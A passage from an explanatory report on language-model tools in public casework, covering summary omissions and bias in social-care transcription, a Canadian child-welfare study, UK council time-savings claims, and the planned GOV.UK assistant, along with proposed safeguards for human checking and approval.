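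A fraud check can't depend on consent, because people with something to hide would refuse. Enforcement isn't improper just because people can't refuse, but the state then has to justify the search in other ways. It should limit the data, use criteria that outsiders can examine, get independent approval beforehand and notify the people concerned, at least afterwards. SyRI used broad data and secret criteria, without independent approval or individual notice. The UK's bank checks do better on the data and partly on the criteria and notice, but they lack independent approval before a search. An agency that combines help and enforcement in one search should meet the stricter requirements for enforcement, because a pensioner who receives a friendly letter about heating can't know which official will read the answer.

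## Language-model assistants in casework

Many social workers in England and Scotland now use a language model to write up their meetings with people who need care. A language model is software trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. An official who relies on its notes reads an account of the case in which the software has selected the details and the wording, and such an account is harder to check than a risk score.

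A score of 81 obviously leaves out almost everything about Lena, so a careful caseworker knows to open her file. But a one-page summary can seem as complete as the file, because nothing on the page shows which facts the model left out. Fluent text also hides uncertainty. Software can attach a warning flag to a doubtful score, but the sentence "her brother lives with her" looks the same whether Lena said so clearly or the model inferred it from a muffled recording.

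### A summary that leaves out one fact

Suppose a social worker, Priya, visits Frank, who is 79 and can't get in or out of bed alone. His daughter Ruth helps him every morning and evening. Near the end of the hour-long visit, Ruth mentions that she starts a night job on 1 June and can then come only in the mornings. A transcription tool records about 9,000 words and condenses them into 300, including: "Frank needs help getting in and out of bed. His daughter visits every morning and evening to provide it. He is happy with the arrangement."

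Priya's manager, who decides on funding, reads the summary and refuses paid evening visits because Ruth already meets the need. From 1 June, Frank has nobody to help him to bed. The manager would have approved the visits if he had known about the job.

Every sentence in the summary is true, so the manager would find no error by checking each one against the recording. To find the omission, he would have to go through the whole recording and look for what the summary leaves out. At 250 words a minute, reading the summary takes just over a minute, while reading the transcript takes 36 minutes.

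Priya has a better chance because she heard Ruth mention the job. She may remember it if she checks the summary that afternoon, but perhaps not after five more visits. She might also have missed the remark if she had been typing her own notes. Imogen Parker works at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studied these tools. In *Scribe and prejudice?*, Parker (2026) accepts that responsible use of them may produce records at least as good as an overstretched social worker's own notes.

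A model's omissions can also differ by sex. According to LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care*, words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" appeared significantly more often when models summarised men's case notes than women's. The models were more likely to omit similar needs in women or describe them in milder terms. A social worker who checks one woman's summary cannot see this difference. A council could test for it by changing only the person's sex in a set of notes and comparing the summaries.

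### Tracking families' progress in Canada

In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) tested a language model on the records of a large Canadian child-welfare agency. The agency was concerned that it stayed involved with some families longer than necessary, and wanted to know whether software could use caseworkers' notes to track families' progress. The data included 52,748 notes and 1,213 plans for 720 families whose cases had closed by June 2025. Each plan listed activities for the family, such as learning to control anger.

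The researchers used Llama 3.1, a model small enough to run on local computers, so no notes went to an outside company. The model summarized each note, then used the summary to classify whether the family was working on an activity in its plan. One researcher made the same classification for 6,031 notes from 100 families and consulted two colleagues at the agency about unclear ones.

| Length of case | Agreement with the researcher | Cohen's kappa | Irrelevant notes marked as progress | Relevant notes missed |
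|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–145 days | 80% | 0.60 | 27% | 14% |
| 146–232 days | 78% | 0.55 | 32% | 14% |
| 233–387 days | 73% | 0.40 | 47% | 15% |
| 388–840 days | 73% | 0.47 | 38% | 13% |

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

κ is 0 if the two agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 if they always agree. In the shortest cases, they would agree by chance on about 50.5 per cent of notes, so κ = (0.804 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) = 0.60.

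The model's main error was marking notes as progress when they showed none. Suppose a family's case has 60 notes, of which 30 show work on the plan. At the rates in the table, the model would mark about 40 notes as progress, 14 of them wrongly. A supervisor looking for stalled cases could easily overlook this family.

Some errors had technical causes. The model treated general remarks about safety as progress on a "safety plan", which has a specific meaning in child welfare. The researchers had removed names to protect privacy, so when a plan required one parent to do something, the model counted it as done if anyone did it. It also missed relevant notes because it did not recognise a hospital's initials or specialised mental-health terms. The version of Llama 3.1 used dates from 2024 and is far smaller than the leading models of 2026, so a newer model would probably make fewer such mistakes.

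The disagreements about what counts as progress would remain even with a better model. One plan required the agency to connect separated parents with a mediator, but the caseworker reluctantly ended up mediating between them to arrange visits. Managers might consider this irrelevant to the plan because it was outside the caseworker's job, while frontline staff might see it as necessary support. In the longest cases, the plans often went out of date. For example, a parent under house arrest could no longer go to meet a child as planned.

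The model was more useful for sorting notes by subject and for short, straightforward cases. It performed worse in the longer cases, which the agency most wanted to understand. Its subject labels did show long cases moving away from their original plans as new concerns arose, such as a parent's drug use or arrest, and the agency staff who co-wrote the study saw value in this overview. But the researchers only spot-checked the labels and did not test whether caseworkers made better decisions with the tool.

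### Time saved and errors found in social work

Transcription tools record a meeting, turn the speech into text and usually draft a summary for the case file. Councils have adopted them quickly, and Parker reports that 85 local authorities were using one such tool in 2025. The tools are attractive because social workers spend at least 68 per cent of their time on writing and other text-based work, according to research cited in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and colleagues, 2026).

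According to CASCAIDr (2026), the Ada Lovelace Institute conducted 39 interviews about AI transcription tools across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025. Most were with social workers. Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, presented the findings in CELCIS's February 2026 webinar, *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*. Some social workers had halved the time they spent producing documents, while others occasionally saved two or three minutes. Many felt more present in meetings because they no longer had to take notes.

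Councils have claimed larger savings. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work in Dumfries and Galloway, told the webinar that a pilot had saved staff "up to nine hours a week on average". Sandwell Council estimated that its trial reduced administrative time by 63 per cent. Neither council describes a comparison group. Morgan's council has since trained 1,100 staff but has only about 300 regular users. If the staff who benefit most are the ones who keep using the tool, their savings will overstate what other staff would gain. The council plans to repeat its study of staff time after a full year of use.

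Evidence from elsewhere is less encouraging. Meers and colleagues cite medical trials in which similar tools significantly reduced the time practitioners spent on records but did not change the time they spent with patients, and occasionally omitted information. The Department for Business and Trade's evaluation of Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose assistant, found no evidence of higher productivity, according to *AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), a policy paper for the Open Rights Group, a British digital-rights campaign.

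The most serious error Bruff described was a note that reported suicidal thoughts the person had not mentioned in the meeting. The social worker removed the passage before the note reached the council's system. Other notes contained wrong names, or described the weather and someone's pets when the important matter was that a child's parents were arguing intensely at home. One social worker called the language her tool used about children "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it. Interviews can show that such errors happen, but not how often.

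### How staff check the notes

Some social workers told the Institute that they compared notes line by line with what they remembered and saved no time. Others took two minutes to look for obvious mistakes. Nobody reported leaving errors in their own records, but some had seen possible errors in colleagues' work.

A council's estimate of time saved is of little use unless it subtracts the time staff spend checking. If Priya used to spend an hour writing up a visit and now spends two minutes checking the tool's version, she saves 58 minutes. If she also reads the full transcript, she saves about 22. Parker wants councils to set aside some of the saved time for review. Morgan says he has not used the saved time to give his staff more cases, but that some other areas have, which may leave their staff too little time to find the tool's errors.

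Dumfries and Galloway requires staff to edit every note before copying it into the case system. Line managers also check that records are personal to the family and don't look as though AI wrote them. These rules make staff take ownership of the notes, but they can meet the first by correcting a spelling mistake. The managers' check concerns style as much as content, so a warm, personal note about Frank could still leave out Ruth's job.

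Meers and colleagues tested how much checking matters to the people affected. They gave 1,102 carers in England one of three descriptions of a care assessment. In one, the social worker typed the notes. In the others, AI summarised a recording, and the social worker either corrected the summary or used it unchecked. The researchers asked whether the social worker had enough information for a fair decision. The percentage who agreed minus the percentage who disagreed was 39 for typed notes, 43 for checked AI summaries and −14 for unchecked ones. The difference between the first two was too small to be statistically reliable.

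Some concerns remained even when the AI notes were checked. The score for respecting privacy fell from 53 with typed notes to 15 with checked AI notes, and the score for treating the applicant as a person fell from 53 to 27. The carers read about a social worker who made sure the summary was accurate, and they might have been less satisfied with one who only skimmed it for two minutes.

Social workers currently accept full responsibility for the notes. BASW's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports the Institute's warning that they could face professional or legal consequences for mistakes. Like Daniel with his 200 flagged claims, Priya can fairly be held responsible for her own checking, but not for how often the tool invents or omits facts. According to Parker, even the councils that buy these tools have no detailed comparison of their accuracy or bias. The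 Institute wants a national centre to evaluate AI in public services and share the evidence.

### A government assistant for the public

The UK government also plans to give the public an assistant of their own. In January 2026 it announced that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, would help build one for GOV.UK, the government's website. According to *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the assistant will serve job seekers first, and the government expected to begin a pilot later that year.

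The assistant is supposed to offer career advice, help people find training and explain which government programmes are available. The Decoder's *UK government taps Anthropic AI to help citizens find jobs* reports that it will be optional, and that users will control their data and be able to opt out at any time. The government describes it as part of a plan to use AI agents, software that can take actions as well as answer questions. City AM's *Whitehall leans on AI to fix failing public services* reports that officials are also testing AI for energy bill support and repetitive form-filling.

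These announcements leave unclear when the assistant would need approval before acting and who would be responsible for its mistakes. Both questions matter little while it only suggests jobs, but they would matter a great deal if it began to deal with several offices on someone's behalf. Suppose Lena asks it to report her lost hours, and it tells the benefits office that she lives alone but the housing office that her brother lives with her. One of these statements must be wrong, and Lena may not have seen either.

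A sensible rule would let the assistant look up guidance and prepare forms without getting Lena's approval each time. It would need her agreement before sending her data to another office or submitting or withdrawing a claim. The department running the assistant would be responsible for anything the assistant sent that differed from what she had approved. She would still be responsible for the facts she supplied.

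Measured results are available for a simpler tool, GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions using official guidance. Hargrove (2026), in *Answers in seconds, 24/7*, reports that more than 7,800 people asked it over 15,000 questions after a quiet release on 26 March 2026, or roughly 300 questions a day until the official launch on 14 May. The government hopes for much heavier use. DSIT's *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* notes that some government call centres take around 100,000 calls a day, and cites research suggesting that the tool could answer up to half of callers' questions. The early figures don't disprove this, because they come from a period without publicity. But they measure only use, not how many answers were correct or whether a wrong one cost anybody money.

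On 20 November, the Cabinet Office's *Government's top AI engineers to help Liverpool's young people into work* (2026) announced new AI tools to guide young people in the Liverpool area into jobs and training. These tools may be unrelated to the Anthropic assistant.

### Keeping the decision with people

If the software linked each sentence of a summary to the transcript passage it was based on, Priya's manager could check a doubtful claim in seconds. GOV.UK Chat already links its answers to the official guidance. People in user research valued the links, though that doesn't show how often they follow them or find mistakes. Links would not have revealed Ruth's job, because the summary didn't mention it. The software could also highlight the parts of the transcript that the summary doesn't use, so the manager would have less text to search for omissions.

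Morgan tries to keep fact-gathering separate from recommendations. He compares his council's tool to a Dictaphone and a typist, and says the council does not ask it to analyse data. But the tool also lists the actions agreed in a meeting, and even a plain summary requires a choice about which facts matter. The separation would be firmer if the manager studied the original record and reached a view before seeing any recommendation. Experiments with other kinds of AI advice support that order, but they do not show whether it works when a model has also selected the facts.

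An assistant that can act needs separate permissions for reading data and taking actions, as Darapaneni and colleagues describe, and these must be enforced at the moment it acts. Lena's assistant could then read her payslip without being able to file a claim. Before any step with legal effect, it should show her what she is agreeing to, such as "You are telling the benefits office that you live alone". A button marked only "Continue" would record her click without giving her a chance to notice a mistake.

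Lena should also be able to hand the matter over to a named official at any point. The official would need the conversation and the documents the assistant had used, or Lena would have to explain everything again. Darapaneni and colleagues want a log entry whenever one AI agent passes work to another. An office could do the same when software passes a case to a person, recording who took over and what they knew at the time.

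Frank and Ruth might be the best people to find an omission. If they could read the summary before the manager decided, Ruth would probably notice that it left out her job. Morgan says that families trust the notes because they can see them, but he gives no figures for how many errors they find. Mackenzie-Gray Scott argues that members of the public should not have to recognise and correct AI errors. That is a good reason to keep the council responsible for checking, since someone in Frank's position may be too ill to read the notes or have no daughter to help. Letting families read them would still add a check.

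There is little evidence that these measures work in casework. Meers and colleagues tested whether carers thought human checking was fair, and user research on GOV.UK Chat found that people liked its links. Neither measured whether a safeguard catches omissions. Confirmation before action, handover to a named official and a record that families can correct are still design proposals in casework, and their effect on decisions has not been measured. A council could test some of them on recordings of acted meetings by removing one important fact from each summary and counting how many reviewers notice, with and without each safeguard.

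### Sorting tasks by variability and risk

Mackenzie-Gray Scott offers a scheme for deciding which public tasks are suitable for AI, based on how much a task varies from case to case and whether an error could interfere with someone's human rights. The examples in the table are illustrations and do not come from his paper.

| Task | Effect of an error | Use of AI | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | Could interfere with rights | Unsuitable | Assessing a child's safety at home |
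| Routine | Could interfere with rights | Practical, but perhaps unsuitable | Checking income against a benefit limit |
| Routine | Unlikely to interfere with rights, and usually reversible | Suitable | Sending appointment reminders |
| Varied | Unlikely to interfere with rights, and usually reversible | Possibly suitable, for instance to test a system | Suggesting careers to explore |

He rejects AI for the first group because unusual cases are common there, and correcting the AI's errors could take up any time it saved. The second group is harder because reliable software encourages automation bias, so reviewers may miss a rare error that causes someone to lose a benefit. Where public bodies do use AI, he thinks many systems should only assist a process that people run, an approach he calls "AI-in-the-loop".

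The scheme is a useful first filter, but he presents it as a general framework and does not test whether different officials would sort the same task the same way. They might well disagree about transcription, which a council could call typing and treat as routine and low-risk. Frank's case suggests that summarising a care assessment belongs in the first group, because every meeting is different and an omission can leave someone without care. That would make the tools unsuitable for assessments, although many social workers find them valuable and their own handwritten notes have gaps too. The scheme does not compare the software's errors with those people already make. Whether an error is reversible also depends on how long it takes to correct, as HMRC's Child Benefit suspensions showed.

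An assistant's actions can fall into different groups within a single conversation. It might suggest a training course to Lena, which is low-risk, and then offer to tell the benefits office that she has enrolled, which could change her payments. An office would therefore have to sort each action separately. Mackenzie-Gray Scott also proposes requiring public bodies to get fresh authorisation before using an AI system for a new purpose. Under that rule, an assistant approved to give career advice could not start filing benefit claims without new approval.
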